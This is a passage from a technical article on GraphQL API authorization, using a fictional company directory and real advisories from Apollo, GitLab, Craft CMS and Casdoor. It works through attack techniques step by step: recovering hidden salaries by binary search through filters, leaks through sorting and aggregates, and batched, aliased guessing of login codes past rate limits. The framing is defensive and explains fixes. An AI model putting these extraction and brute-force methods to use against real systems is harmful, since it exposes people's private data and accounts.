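Some developers respond to these failures by making identifiers impossible to guess. Ben's identifier becomes a long random string instead of the number 17, so an attacker who doesn't know the string can't request his record. CISA recommends random identifiers, and they would have helped at Beam Living, where the identifier was something that friends, employers and advertisers already know. They also make bulk theft harder. OWASP points out that a caller can use aliases to try many identifiers in one GraphQL request, which a limit on the number of requests may not catch. Random strings make such guessing hopeless, even though it is easy with consecutive numbers.

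But a flexible query API returns identifiers to its callers in normal use. The directory's types don't have an `id` field yet, but they will need one once the app has to open a colleague's page. Ana can then request the identifiers of her manager, his other reports, and everyone on her projects. She legitimately needs some of these. If the `employee` field has no other protection, she can use any of these identifiers to fetch that person's whole record.

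Random identifiers don't protect against the many queries that need no identifier. Of the 53 paths to a salary counted in the previous section, 21 begin at `me`, which takes no argument.

Some systems, such as file-sharing services with an "anyone with the link" option, grant access to anyone who knows a secret address. This works tolerably well because the owner chooses whom to send the link to. In the directory, however, the server returns identifiers in response to anyone's queries, and they end up in logs, browser histories and old messages. If Ana leaves Atlas, the company can end her membership, but she may still have the project's identifier. For this reason, CISA's recommendation to use random identifiers includes a note that they should not serve as security capabilities, meaning secrets that grant access to whoever holds them.

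## Field-level checks and what hidden fields still reveal

A field-level check adds the field `f`, the property the caller wants to read or set, to the inputs of the object-level check:

```text
object check:  policy(c, a, o)
field check:   policy(c, a, o, f)
```

In principle, one field check could cover the record as well. In practice, developers usually write it as a rule about the field, such as "staff may read names", and leave the record to a separate check. Passing one check then doesn't imply passing the other. Suppose the company has hired a new finance chief, Dana, and is hiding her record until it announces the appointment:

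| | Field rule allows | Field rule refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Object check allows** | Ben's name | Ben's salary |
| **Object check refuses** | Dana's name | Dana's salary |

Ana should receive only the value in the top left. The server would also give her Ben's salary if it used only object-level checks. If it used only field-level checks, it would give her Dana's name, which is what the company wants to hide.

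GitLab recommends field checks for plain values that need stricter access than the rest of their record. A field check can examine only the parent object, so it works well for `salary`, whose parent is the employee record.

### Reading a property and setting it

The guide *API 03:2023* describes a common mistake in how APIs return data. The server returns the whole record, the app displays only the parts its user should see, and an attacker calls the API directly to get the rest. A GraphQL server returns only the fields a caller selects, so the mistake there is letting callers select fields they shouldn't see. For example, developers might add `salary` to the schema for a page that only the payroll team sees, and any engineer can then request it.

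For writing, suppose the developers let `updateEmployee` take an input object, which is a group of values passed as one argument:

```graphql
input EmployeeInput {
  email: String
  salary: Int
  projectIds: [ID!]
}
```

```js
if (!can(user, "update", employee)) throw notFound();
return save(employee, input);
```

This code correctly checks whether the user may update the record. Ana may update her own record, so she passes, and `save` then stores every property she included. She can raise her own salary and add Borealis to her projects, which gives her access to its documents.

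GraphQL offers some protection because validation rejects any property that the input type doesn't declare, so Ana can't set a database column that is missing from `EmployeeInput`. But the protection is weak if payroll staff and engineers share one input type, or if a tool generates the type from every column in a table. Separate input types for the two groups would help, provided the server also checks who may use the payroll one.

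Permission to set a property doesn't imply permission to read it. Ana may set her password, but nobody should be able to read it.

### The same value in another field

A rule attached to `Employee.salary` protects only that field, so if the developers add a `monthlyPay` field calculated from the salary, it needs the same rule. Apollo Federation, which combines several GraphQL APIs into one, had a flaw of this kind in 2025. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Apollo/Composition package*, the software did not require fields that depended on protected data to have the same access rules as that data, so callers could reach protected values through the dependent fields.

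Interfaces create another opening. Suppose the company adds a `Contractor` type and an interface called `Worker`, which declares the fields that employees and contractors share. There are now three places for a salary rule: `Worker.salary`, `Employee.salary` and `Contractor.salary`. The GraphQL specification does not define whether a directive on an interface also applies to the types that implement it, and Apollo's software had flaws in both directions:

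- OSV's *GHSA-x33c-7c2v-mrj9* (2025) describes how Apollo Router, the gateway that receives the queries, ignored rules on the object types when all of them had the same rule. If the developers protected `Employee.salary` and `Contractor.salary` but not `Worker.salary`, a caller could read salaries through the interface.
- OSV's *GHSA-mx7m-j9xf-62hw* (2025), published eight days later, describes the reverse. If the developers protected only `Worker.salary`, a caller could name the `Employee` type in a fragment and read the field there.

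Both flaws have a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Apollo fixed the second by rejecting access rules that developers write on interfaces and instead generating the interface rules from those on the object types. GitLab's system works similarly, since developers can attach rules only to concrete types.

A union has no fields of its own, so callers select fields on its member types. The risk is that a member type may copy data that is protected on another type. If the directory's search returned an `EmployeeResult` type with its own `salary` field, a rule on `Employee` would not protect that field.

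### Hiding a field from introspection

A field hidden from introspection may still be available to anyone who knows or guesses its name. Some developers remove a field such as `salary` from introspection to protect it, but its resolver may still run when a query requests it.

Field names are easy to learn. The PostGraphile wiki's *Disable GraphQL introspection* points out that anyone can see which fields an app requests and reconstruct much of the schema from its queries. It calls disabling introspection "at best security through obscurity". The documentation of GraphQL Yoga, a server library, warns that when a caller misspells a field, the server may suggest the correct name, even with introspection turned off.

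Libraries differ in what hiding a field means. According to Debian's copy of its documentation, GraphQL Ruby treats a hidden field as nonexistent for the whole query. Introspection omits the field, and a query that names it fails validation. async-graphql's *Hide content in introspection* says its `visible` setting helps avoid "unnecessary misunderstandings", which is a reason to tidy the schema, not a promise of secrecy. Developers who rely on such a setting should test whether the hidden field still resolves.

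Even GraphQL Ruby's stricter version can't enforce Ana's salary rule because, like a gateway, it doesn't use the employee records when deciding access. To hide `salary` from her on other records, it would have to hide the field on her own too. Hiding works better for something like an unreleased feature, whose name is itself a secret.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose the developers declare `salary` as a non-null `Int!`, and Ana requests Ben's name and salary. The server refuses the salary with an error, and she gets this:

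```json
{
  "data": { "me": { "manager": null } },
  "errors": [
    {
      "message": "Not authorized",
      "path": ["me", "manager", "salary"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Because the `null` has moved up, the reply omits Ben's name, which she is allowed to read. She can also tell that a manager exists, because the reply for an employee with no manager would contain the same `null` but no error. The GraphQL specification recommends giving the full path to the failed field even if the reply no longer contains that field.

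The server can silently refuse access to a nullable field by returning `null`, but it can't do this for a non-null field, because the specification requires an error when such a field is `null`. Hasura's *Nulls in GraphQL* lists four possible reasons for a `null` in a nullable field: the value is absent, the server is hiding it, fetching it failed, or an error propagated up from a nested field. This ambiguity hides the refusal from the caller, though it also inconveniences honest callers.

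A refused field can remove more data when it is inside a list. If the schema declares `reports` as `[Employee!]`, one refused salary replaces the whole list with `null`. If the schema allows null entries, each colleague whose salary is refused appears as `null`, and Ana can count those entries.

The same problem affects records that point to hidden ones. In *GraphQL error*, a user of the Dgraph database explained that some callers should see a note but not its author. The schema required every note to have an author, so queries for those notes failed. In the directory, if `Document.author` were non-null, hiding Dana's record would blank out any document she had written and return an error pointing to the author.

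If a restricted field is nullable, denying access to it does not also blank the object that contains it. Developers should make such fields nullable from the start, because apps written for a non-null field may break when it changes, as Sallai explains in *GraphQL non-nullable fields can lead to cascading null errors* (2024). Sallai also advises against returning a placeholder such as "ACCESS DENIED" to keep the field non-null.

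The blanking may become optional. GraphQL.js' *Disabling Error Propagation* describes an experimental setting in version 17 that returns `null` only for the failed field. A proposal to add a similar choice to the specification is still under discussion, and in August 2026 the GraphQL working group decided that blanking will always remain the default. With blanking off, Ana would receive Ben's name, but the error would still show that the server had refused his salary. If a server relies on blanking to hide a record, a caller who turned it off would receive the record's other fields, unless the server checked access to the record separately.

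### Recovering a salary through a filter

A server can also use a value without returning it. Suppose the company adds a filter so that payroll staff can find everyone above a certain salary:

```graphql
type Employee {
  reports(minSalary: Int): [Employee]
  # other fields as before
}
```

Ana queries for the people who report to Ben, with `minSalary` set to 80,000, and requests only their names. She is allowed to read names, so every field-level check on the reply passes, and the `salary` resolver never runs. But she still learns who on the team earns at least 80,000 and who earns less.

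Suppose Chloe, who also reports to Ben, earns 81,500, and Ana knows only that the figure is a whole number from 0 to 262,143. That leaves 262,144 possibilities. She can halve them with each request by choosing a threshold in the middle of the remaining range:

| Threshold | Is Chloe on the list? | Remaining range | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | No | 0 to 131,071 | 131,072 |
| 65,536 | Yes | 65,536 to 131,071 | 65,536 |
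| 98,304 | No | 65,536 to 98,303 | 32,768 |
| 81,920 | No | 65,536 to 81,919 | 16,384 |

After 18 answers only one value is left, because 262,144 is 2 to the power of 18. Finding a real salary takes fewer answers. If Ana knows that everyone earns a whole number of thousands between 30,000 and 157,000, there are 128 possibilities and seven answers are enough.

Aliases let her test several thresholds in one request. With `t` thresholds per request, each request divides the remaining range into `t + 1` parts, so she needs enough requests `r` that:

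```text
(t + 1)^r >= 262,144
```

| Thresholds per request | Requests needed | Thresholds in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 63 | 3 | 189 |
| 511 | 2 | 1,022 |

In the last row, the first request divides the range into 512 parts of 512 values each, and the second finds Ben's exact value within one part. The first request also narrows the value for everyone else on Ben's team to one part, since each list shows who is above its threshold.

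Filters can expose text too, such as a secret token of 64 hexadecimal characters. If a filter can test how the token starts, an attacker can find it one character at a time. Each character has 16 possible values, so this takes at most 15 guesses per character and 960 in total, whereas guessing the whole token at once is infeasible. If a filter can test whether the token comes before or after a given string in sorted order, the attacker needs only 256 answers.

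### Filters in real products

Graphcool, a framework that generated GraphQL APIs, had this flaw. The security blog raz0r.name describes a test in which callers could read a user's name but not the password. Graphcool had automatically added filters for the password anyway, including one that tested its first characters. A wrong guess returned an empty result, while a correct guess matched the user's record and produced a permission error, which confirmed the guess.

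The security company Stratus Security found that the OData filter in Microsoft's Dynamics 365 and Power Apps lacked access control on a table of contacts, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Dynamics 365 and Power Apps Web API* (2025). The table held phone numbers, financial data and password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords). An attacker could recover a hash by testing one character at a time, then try to crack it. Microsoft had addressed the flaw by May 2024.

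Many servers build their filters with an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between a program's objects and the rows of a database. *plORMbing your Django ORM*, from the security company elttam, introduced the term "ORM leak" for flaws that let callers reach sensitive data through such a library. Brown (2025), in *ORM Leaking More Than You Joined For*, reports that basic ORM leaks appear more often in elttam's tests than similar flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands. ORMs are good at preventing SQL injection, but they can't determine which fields a particular caller should be able to search.

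These filters can often follow relationships, as queries do. If Ana could filter a project's documents by their author's salary, she could recover Ben's salary from a list of document titles. Even when the answer doesn't appear in the reply, a tool that elttam also developed can infer hidden values from how long the server takes to respond.

### Sorting and aggregates

If Ana can sort Ben's reports by salary, she learns their order and, because she knows her own salary, who earns more than she does. Sorting reveals exact values if the caller can change an entry in the same column. For example, Ana could work out Ben's private phone number by repeatedly editing her own, sorting the staff by phone number, and checking each time whether she comes before or after him. Some servers also build the marker for the next page from the sorted value, so the marker can contain the value itself.

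Dynamics 365 had this problem as well. Stratus Security found that sorting through FetchXML, another of the product's query languages, worked on any column and completely bypassed the access controls.

An aggregate, such as a count or an average, combines values from several records and can reveal hidden ones. Suppose each project has an `averageSalary` field, and Ana and Chloe are the only members of a project whose average is 76,750. Their salaries add up to 153,500, so anyone who knows that Ana earns 72,000 can work out that Chloe earns 81,500. A maximum can be worse than an average, since it is always somebody's exact salary.

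A reporting tool may also expose the records behind a total directly, so that no arithmetic is needed. According to GBHackers' *Microsoft Power BI Vulnerability Let Attackers Access Organizations Sensitive Data* (2024), anyone who could view a shared Power BI report could also retrieve its hidden columns and the detailed records behind aggregated or anonymized figures. Microsoft regarded this as a feature.

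### Permission to read must cover every use

A caller who may not read a value should not be able to filter, sort or aggregate by it either. The set `T(R, D)` in the formula from the second section has to include every value the server examines, even if the reply leaves it out. When Ana filters the people who report to Ben by salary, the server reads the salary of everyone on the team, but the policy allows her to read only her own.

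The server can reject such a query, but it must do so before comparing any values, or whether it refuses may depend on the query's result, as it did in Graphcool. It can instead treat as missing every salary that Ana isn't allowed to read. Her filter would then find only her, her sorted list would put everyone else in an order unrelated to pay, and any average would include only her own salary. Payroll staff could use the same filter and get full results.

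### Defences and their gaps

The simplest defence is to leave the argument out. If `reports` has no `minSalary`, validation rejects any query that uses it. Developers should also read the schema their tools generate, because it may contain filters they never wrote, as Graphcool's did for passwords. Removing the argument takes a useful feature away from payroll staff, and related information can still reveal an approximate salary. If the company publishes a pay range for each job grade, filtering by grade reveals roughly what Chloe earns.

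Listing the fields that callers may filter by is safer than listing the forbidden ones. Harbor, software for storing packaged programs, had to fix the same leak three times. Anyone with permission to list users could filter them by their stored password data. The first fix marked those fields as forbidden, but Brown's team found that the underlying ORM could misread a filter beginning with a permitted field as one on a forbidden field. The second fix restricted the form of the filters, but filters using Harbor's own shorthand for approximate matches could bypass it. The third fix validated the whole expression by accepting only listed operators.

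Restricting the operators alone is not enough. Brown describes an application built with Microsoft's OData library whose developer had disabled text searches on sensitive fields but overlooked "greater than" and "less than", which the testers used to recover a full value. An exact-match filter reveals less per request, but Ana could still find a salary among 128 plausible values in at most 127 guesses. A general search box can have the same flaw even if users can't choose which fields it searches. Directus, a content management system, included users' access tokens and two-factor secrets in its searches.

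For aggregates, the company could require a minimum group size, such as five people. This prevents the calculation for Ana and Chloe's two-person project, but not a comparison between two larger groups:

```text
Ben's six reports:        6 x 78,000 = 468,000
the same without Chloe:   5 x 77,300 = 386,500
difference:                             81,500
```

Both groups meet the minimum. The company can make this harder by offering averages only for fixed groups, such as whole departments, instead of letting callers choose the members. But if Chloe is the only person to join a department in March, the February and March averages can still reveal her salary. A minimum of five also protects less than it seems to if group members tell each other their salaries.

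A query budget limits how many requests or comparisons a caller may make. It helps stop callers from guessing long tokens, which takes hundreds of answers, but does little to stop them from finding a salary, which takes eighteen searches. Payroll staff run that many in an ordinary morning. Even a budget of ten answers would narrow Chloe's salary to a range of 256 values, close enough for most purposes, and a colleague with a separate budget could then find the exact figure.

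## When the query engine skips the check

Complete mediation is the principle that every access to every object must pass the authorization check. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 list of design principles for secure systems. A company can write correct rules for salaries and documents and still break this principle if part of its server can reach a record without applying them.

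As before, `T(R, D)` is the set of triples `(a, o, f)` for everything the server does while answering a request. Let `C(R, D)` be the set of triples that the server checks against the policy.

```text
complete mediation:    every triple in T is also in C
missing rule:          a triple is in C, and the policy wrongly allows it
rule never consulted:  a triple is in T but not in C
```

If no rule covers salaries, the server checks the policy and the policy allows Ana to read Ben's salary. The developers can fix this by writing the rule. If the rule exists but the server never checks it, the policy code looks correct and its tests pass, so the developers have to find the code that bypassed the rule.

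Some of the object-level failures described earlier were of this second type. For example, the check on the `project` field never ran when Ana reached the same project through Ben, because a developer had left a check out of one resolver. The flaws below are instead in the code that reads, routes and runs queries, where one mistake can affect every type in the schema.

### Two readings of one request

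Servers often check a request in one component and carry it out in another. Both components have to interpret the request, and if their interpretations differ, the server authorizes one action and performs another.

Casdoor, open-source software that manages logins and permissions for other applications, had this problem in requests that did not use GraphQL. One Casdoor installation can serve several organizations, each with its own administrators. According to CERT/CC's *Casdoor authentication server is vulnerable to authorization bypass* (2026), the authorization filter read the target of a request from the web address, while the code that carried out the request read it from the body. An administrator of one organization could therefore pass the check for their own organization and add or delete users in another.

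The flaw affected versions up to 3.115.0. CERT/CC could not reach the developers and knew of no patch when it published its warning on September 3, 2026.

The same mistake in the company directory would look like this:

```js
// Filter, which runs first
const target = await loadEmployee(request.query.id);
if (!can(user, "update", target)) throw notFound();

// Handler, which runs next
const employee = await loadEmployee(request.body.id);
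return save(employee, request.body.changes);
```

The filter may check Ana's record while the handler changes Ben's. A reviewer who reads only the filter will miss this, because the filter contains a correct object-level check for the right action. The handler should use the record that the filter loaded and checked, so that there is no second identifier that could differ from the first.

With GraphQL, a gateway has more ways to misjudge what the server will run or return. One request can contain several named operations, along with a separate value that specifies which one to run. A gateway that inspects only the first operation may approve a harmless query while the server runs a mutation that appears later in the request. Aliases can also defeat a gateway that removes salaries from replies by looking for the label `salary`, because it will miss the field if Ana has given it the alias `pay`.

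Eager loading can add another component that reads data. The server scans the query in advance for related records it will need, such as each document's author, and fetches them together instead of separately. The loader may use the application's internal list of relationships, which can include some that the developers left out of the schema.

A flaw in Craft CMS's eager loading, CVE-2026-79987, was much more serious than the address leak described earlier. In *Craft CMS Unauthenticated RCE via GraphQL Eager-Load Injection*, CryptoCat traces how a query to the public schema could get past validation. Craft then reused the parsed query, and a hidden field called `uploader` led to user records. The attacker could also control callbacks, the functions that the loader runs as it fetches records, which let someone without an account run commands on the server. Such an attacker can read the site's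 data without the API, so the site's field-level rules offer little protection.

### A second entrance to the same engine

A check can also be correct at one endpoint and missing from another that leads to the same code. Suppose the company issues some read-only access tokens, and `/graphql` refuses any mutation sent with one. The company later adds a `/dashboard` endpoint, which passes requests to the same GraphQL engine. Its developers expect dashboards to send only queries, so they don't repeat the check. A client with a read-only token can now change email addresses by sending a mutation to `/dashboard`.

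GitLab had a similar flaw in GLQL, its query language for embedding live lists of issues and other items in pages. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14592* (2026) describes how a logged-in user could perform unauthorized operations by submitting GraphQL mutations through the GLQL endpoint. The flaw affected GitLab from version 18.6 until the fixes in 18.6.6, 18.7.4 and 18.8.4, and its severity score was only 3.7 out of 10. In a case like the dashboard's, checks inside the resolvers would limit the harm, because they run whichever endpoint receives the request. With those checks, Ana's read-only token could still change her own email address, but not Ben's.

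Directus's developers had restricted introspection, but a resolver on another GraphQL endpoint returned an equivalent description of the schema without applying the restriction, according to GitLab's advisory database. People who weren't logged in could learn the names and relationships of the data open to the public. This is a smaller problem than exposing the data itself, but an administrator who believed the introspection setting covered the whole product would be wrong.

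Anonymous users could reach the Craft flaw through GraphQL, but CryptoCat found that a logged-in user with few privileges could also reach the same vulnerable code through a search feature. Turning off GraphQL would have closed only the first route.

### The GitLab directive

In August 2026 GitLab fixed a flaw that let a stranger delete public projects through a feature meant to keep GitLab's pages working during upgrades. A newer GitLab page can send a query to a server still running an older version. If the query includes a field that the older server doesn't support, validation normally rejects the whole query. GitLab's *Backend GraphQL API guide* mentions an incident in which some users' sidebar failed to load because of incompatible versions.

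GitLab addressed this with a directive, `@gl_introduced`, which marks a field with the version that introduced it. A server older than that version was supposed to drop the field from the query and return `null` instead.

In *CVE-2026-19478*, an analysis for the security company Greenbone, Lee explains that when the server met an unknown field marked in this way, it created a field with that name so that the query could continue. The new field had no resolver. GitLab builds its API with GraphQL Ruby, which by default resolves such a field by looking for a method (a function belonging to the record) with the same name.

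Developers choose the name for ordinary fields, so they know which method will run, but here the caller chose it. The library could call any method on a project record that needed no arguments, whether it read, changed or deleted the record.

GitLab had safeguards at several points, but none was looking for this:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the request |
|---|---|
| Endpoint-level check | Anyone may send queries about public projects |
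| Validation | The server had created the missing field |
| Object-level check | Anyone may view a public project |
| Field-level check | No developer had defined the field or given it a rule |

GitLab's rules would have blocked a stranger from deleting a project, but the server checked the rule for viewing instead and then performed the deletion. The triple for the deletion was in `T` but not in `C`. A resolver that always returned `null` would have kept the feature's documented behaviour without calling any method.

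The fallback was also widely available. RubyDoc.info's *Module* lists it as part of GitLab's base classes for objects, interfaces, mutations and subscriptions, from which developers build individual types. Reviewing the project type alone would not have revealed the problem, because the code that caused it was elsewhere.

### From patch to attack in two days

GitLab (2026) released the fix on August 17, after a researcher using the name hiimguardian reported the flaw through its bug bounty program. GitLab rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, with a high impact on the integrity and availability of data and a low impact on confidentiality. An attacker could exploit the flaw without an account or any action by a user.

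| Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|
| 18.2 up to 18.11.10 | 18.11.11 |
| 19.0 up to 19.0.7 | 19.0.8 |
| 19.1 up to 19.1.5 | 19.1.6 |
| 19.2 up to 19.2.3 | 19.2.4 |

GitLab had already patched the services it hosts, so the organizations at risk were those running their own copies. ThaiCERT's *GitLab Releases Emergency Patch for Critical GraphQL Vulnerability Affecting Self-Managed Servers* notes that the release came only five days after the regular update and included no patches for versions 18.2 through 18.10. Administrators of those versions had to move to a newer branch, which usually takes more preparation than a small update.

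The security company watchTowr reproduced the flaw within minutes of its disclosure, using only the advisory and the patch, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. On August 18, watchTowr warned that attackers using AI would probably do the same soon. On August 19, it reported the first attempts to exploit the flaw, against its honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks).

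According to watchTowr, a single request could delete a repository, ban a project's maintainers or forge the record of a merge. Patrick Münch of the security company Mondoo considered the forged records worse than the deletions. An attacker could make a malicious change look as though a trusted colleague had approved it, and the company that owns the code might then ship it to customers.

It is less clear how much damage attackers did. Lee reported on August 24 that several working exploits were public and that the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL listed exploitation as confirmed. A day later, NCSC's *Critical Vulnerability in GitLab CE/EE* (2026), an Irish government advisory, noted that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The honeypots show that attackers tried to exploit the flaw, but none of these accounts names an organization that lost a project.

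GitLab withholds its own description of a security flaw for 90 days after the patch, in this case until mid-November. The delay gave administrators little extra time, because researchers could use the patch to locate the flaw, and Lee published the cause after a week. GitLab offered no workaround, and OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, advised organizations that couldn't upgrade immediately to block all access to GitLab. watchTowr suggested blocking only GraphQL requests from people who weren't logged in. This would have prevented anonymous attacks but broken any public pages that depended on those requests.

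### Batches and forged requests

The same release fixed CVE-2026-19650, a flaw in how GitLab handled multiplex queries, its term for batches of GraphQL queries sent in one HTTP request.

A browser may attach a user's login cookie to a request even when another website triggered it. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's page uses this to make changes in the user's name. One common defence is to refuse changes sent by GET, the type of HTTP request that browsers use to open links and load images. In GraphQL, the server has to read the query to apply this defence, because queries and mutations go to the same address.

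GitLab's server did not validate batched requests properly, so an attacker without an account could run mutations through GET. A check written for single queries can fail like this when it receives a list. It misses mutations in the list because it inspects only the place where a single query would be, and the engine then runs every query in the list.

GitLab scored this flaw at 7.1, lower than the directive flaw, partly because the attack required some action by a user. A week after the patch, Lee knew of no exploitation. The resolvers' permission checks offer little protection against this kind of forgery, because the server treats the request as coming from the logged-in user, who may well have permission to make the change.

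### Why limits on requests miscount

Rate limits can have the same mismatch between what the server checks and what it then does. The rule might be "no more than five attempts a minute", but a gateway that counts HTTP requests would allow five requests a minute, and each GraphQL request can contain many attempts.

For example, suppose the company directory sends staff a six-digit login code, valid for ten minutes, and checks it with a mutation called `confirmCode`. The gateway allows five requests a minute, or 50 while a code is valid. An attacker who knows Ben's password requests a new code every ten minutes and tries to guess it. If each request carries `b` queries with `k` aliased guesses in each, the attacker's chance with each code is:

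```text
guesses = 50 x b x k
chance  = guesses / 1,000,000
```

| Contents of each request | Guesses per code | Chance per code | Time to a better than even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 50 | 0.005% | About 96 days |
| One query with 100 aliased guesses | 5,000 | 0.5% | About 23 hours |
| Ten queries with 100 aliased guesses each | 50,000 | 5% | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The gateway records the same five requests a minute in every row. Turning off batching would prevent the case in the last row but not the one above it, which uses aliases. Aliases are part of the GraphQL language, and ordinary apps need them.

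Counting operations instead of requests would catch the batch, but a query with a hundred aliases is still one operation. Counting the fields in the query's text comes closer, but it undercounts when the query reuses a fragment. If a fragment contains ten aliased searches and the query inserts it under ten different employees, the server runs a hundred searches. Lists are harder still, because a search under `reports` runs once for each person on the team and the gateway doesn't have the team's size.

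Many GraphQL servers give each query a complexity score and refuse those that score too high. GitLab adds one point per field by default and lets developers assign more to fields that make the server work harder. This limits how many guesses fit into one query, but a login check may add few points because the score is designed to measure server work, and checking a code takes very little. With a maximum of 200 points and one point per guess, an attacker could make nearly 200 guesses per query. If the limit applies to each query, a batch of ten queries allows ten times as many guesses.

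GitLab can also limit how many times a field runs in one request. If a query needs the field for more records than that, the server returns an error. GitLab introduced this limit for fields that are slow to load in bulk, but it counts the right thing, because it counts each time the field runs. The limit alone would not protect the login code, since the count starts again with the next request.

To limit guesses, `confirmCode` needs a counter that belongs to Ben's account and continues across requests. The server should increase the counter in one atomic step before it compares each guess with the code. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both read a count of four and go ahead. With a limit of five attempts per code, the attacker's chance of guessing the code is 0.0005%, however many aliases or batches the request contains. A limit on HTTP requests is still useful for stopping floods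 of traffic before the server spends time parsing them.

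## Where the check can be enforced

Developers can put an authorization check in the resolvers and the business logic they call, in schema directives, in a gateway in front of the service, or in the database. To compare these places, suppose Ana requests the documents of her project Atlas and the salaries of its members:

```graphql
query {
  project(id: "p7") {
    documents { title }
    members { name salary }
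  }
}
```

In this example, Atlas has three documents, including the restructuring plan that only managers may read. Its members are Ana (who earns 72,000), Chloe (81,500) and Ben (95,500). The correct reply contains two document titles, three names and one salary, Ana's own.

### Resolvers and the business logic beneath them

Business logic is the part of an application that applies the company's rules, whichever interface a request came through. The GraphQL Foundation recommends putting authorization there and having the resolvers call it:

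```js
// Business logic
const employees = {
  getSalary({ user, employee }) {
    const allowed = user.id === employee.id || user.isPayroll;
    return allowed ? employee.salary : null;
  },
};

// Resolver
const salary = (employee, _, { user }) =>
  employees.getSalary({ user, employee });
```

The server then decides Ana's request in four steps:

1. The `project` resolver asks the business logic for Atlas, which confirms that Ana is a member and returns the record.
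2. The `documents` resolver asks for the Atlas documents that Ana may read, and gets two.
3. The `members` resolver gets three employee records, whose names Ana may read.
4. The `salary` resolver runs three times and returns 72,000, `null` and `null`.

At each step the code has Ana's identity, the action and the record, and it can look up anything else it needs. That is enough for every rule the directory has had so far.

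GraphQL.js' *Authorization Strategies* accepts checks in resolvers for learning and prototypes, but it too recommends putting them in the business logic for production. A check in a resolver protects only the GraphQL API, so a REST route or nightly export that calls `getSalary` directly would bypass it. The GraphQL Foundation advises passing `getSalary` a complete user record instead of a token, so that the business logic doesn't have to repeat the authentication.

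This arrangement is weak because nothing forces a resolver to call the function. If a developer adds `salary` to the schema without writing a resolver, GraphQL.js returns the property from the employee record and `getSalary` never runs. The schema looks the same either way, so a reviewer has to read the code behind each field.

The company can reduce this risk by having the business logic load the records too. If the loading function gives Ana a copy of Ben's record without the salary, a forgotten call produces `null` instead of 95,500. This works only if the resolvers cannot reach the database any other way. Filters such as `minSalary` must also go through the business logic.

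### Rules written in the schema

A directive puts the rule next to the field or type it protects:

```graphql
type Employee {
  name: String
  salary: Int @auth(rule: SELF_OR_PAYROLL)
}

type Document @auth(rule: CAN_READ) {
  title: String
}
```

GraphQL.js treats directives like these as annotations with no effect, so developers have to write the code that enforces them. Usually the server wraps each annotated field's resolver at startup. When Ana's query arrives, the wrapper around `salary` receives her identity and an employee record, applies the rule, and calls the original resolver only if the rule allows it. For documents, the server loads the list, applies the rule to each record, and removes the restructuring plan, so Ana gets the correct reply.

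The wrapper has the same information as the business logic, and the GraphQL Foundation advises keeping the rule in the business logic even if a directive triggers it. `SELF_OR_PAYROLL` would then be the name of a shared function. Directives don't protect fields that nobody has annotated or data accessed outside GraphQL.

The main advantage of defining authorization rules in the schema is that a reviewer can see which fields have rules, and a test can list those that don't. Chu (2025), in *Introducing Authorization for Apollo MCP Server*, argues that rules defined once in the schema apply consistently to ordinary queries and to agents' tool calls, without custom authorization code for each endpoint.

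But software can ignore an annotation, leaving a field less protected than it appears. Neo4j, which makes a graph database, reported such a flaw in its GraphQL library. If developers required a login for all queries and an administrator role for one field, the library could discard the stricter rule and let any logged-in user use that field. The flaw affected top-level fields with custom resolvers.

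Some actions may have no annotation. Neo4j has rules for creating and deleting a relationship between two records, but none for changing the relationship's properties. In its example, a user who isn't allowed to edit a film can still change which role an actor played in it.

Developers can catch the first problem by sending requests that the server should refuse, instead of trusting the schema. They can handle missing annotations by making the server reject any field without a rule. GitLab does this for one kind of access token.

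### GitLab's rules for people and for tokens

GitLab's API combines schema rules with business logic. A developer writes `authorize :read_project` on the project type, and a policy system shared with the rest of the application decides who has that ability. Developers can attach such rules to types, fields and resolvers. A resolver's rule can check either the parent, before the resolver runs, or the result. The server returns `null` for a single record that fails its check and removes failing records from lists.

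In GitLab's system, the directory would need a rule on the document type and another on the `salary` field, because plain numbers can't have rules of their own.

These rules concern what a person may do. A second set limits granular personal access tokens, which carry only chosen permissions for chosen projects or groups. According to GitLab's *GraphQL Granular Token Authorization*, the server runs this check for every field before the field's resolver:

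1. If the request uses another kind of token, skip the check.
2. If the field is exempt, skip the check.
3. Look for a rule on the field itself, then on the type that contains it, then (if that type is an interface) on the record's concrete type, and finally on the type the field returns. Use the first rule found.
4. Find the project or group that the data belongs to, from an argument or from the record.
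5. Confirm that the token has the required permission there.

If step 3 finds no rule, the server returns an error. So if a developer forgets to write a rule for a field, the field won't work with these tokens, which someone will probably notice, instead of working for everybody.

Both exemptions are deliberate. One covers the field that holds a mutation's result, such as the `issue` returned by `createIssue`, because the server has already authorized the mutation. The issue type's rule still applies to the fields inside that issue, so a token that may create issues but not read them should not receive the new issue's title. The other exemption covers fields that report what the caller is allowed to do.

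GitLab applies all of its rules for people together, so a new rule can only narrow access. For granular tokens, it uses only the first rule it finds, so a rule on a field replaces the one on the type and can widen access if it is more lenient. GitLab advises developers to put the rule at only one level.

The token check also works at the level of a project or group, so it can't distinguish a confidential issue from an ordinary one in the same project. The person's own permissions have to restrict access to the confidential issue. According to GitLab's documentation, the feature is behind two feature flags, which are settings that turn a feature on for selected users.

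### A gateway in front of the service

In Apollo Federation, each service has its own schema. Developers write rules there, and Apollo Router enforces them before it passes a query on to the services. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization in the GraphOS Router* describes three directives:

| Directive | What the router requires |
|---|---|
| `@authenticated` | The request comes from a logged-in caller |
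| `@requiresScopes` | The caller's token carries certain scopes |
| `@policy` | Custom code has approved a named policy for this request |

Suppose the company puts `@requiresScopes` on `Project.documents`, with the scope `read:documents`, and `@policy` on `Employee.salary`, with a policy called `read_salary`. The router handles Ana's query like this:

1. It verifies her token and reads the claims in it, such as her identifier and scopes.
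2. It collects the rules for the fields in her query.
3. It finds `read:documents` in her token, so it keeps the `documents` field.
4. It sends the name `read_salary` to a coprocessor, a separate program that the company writes, which answers true or false.
5. If the answer is false or missing, the router removes `salary` from the query and sends the rest to the services. The reply then has `null` for all three salaries.

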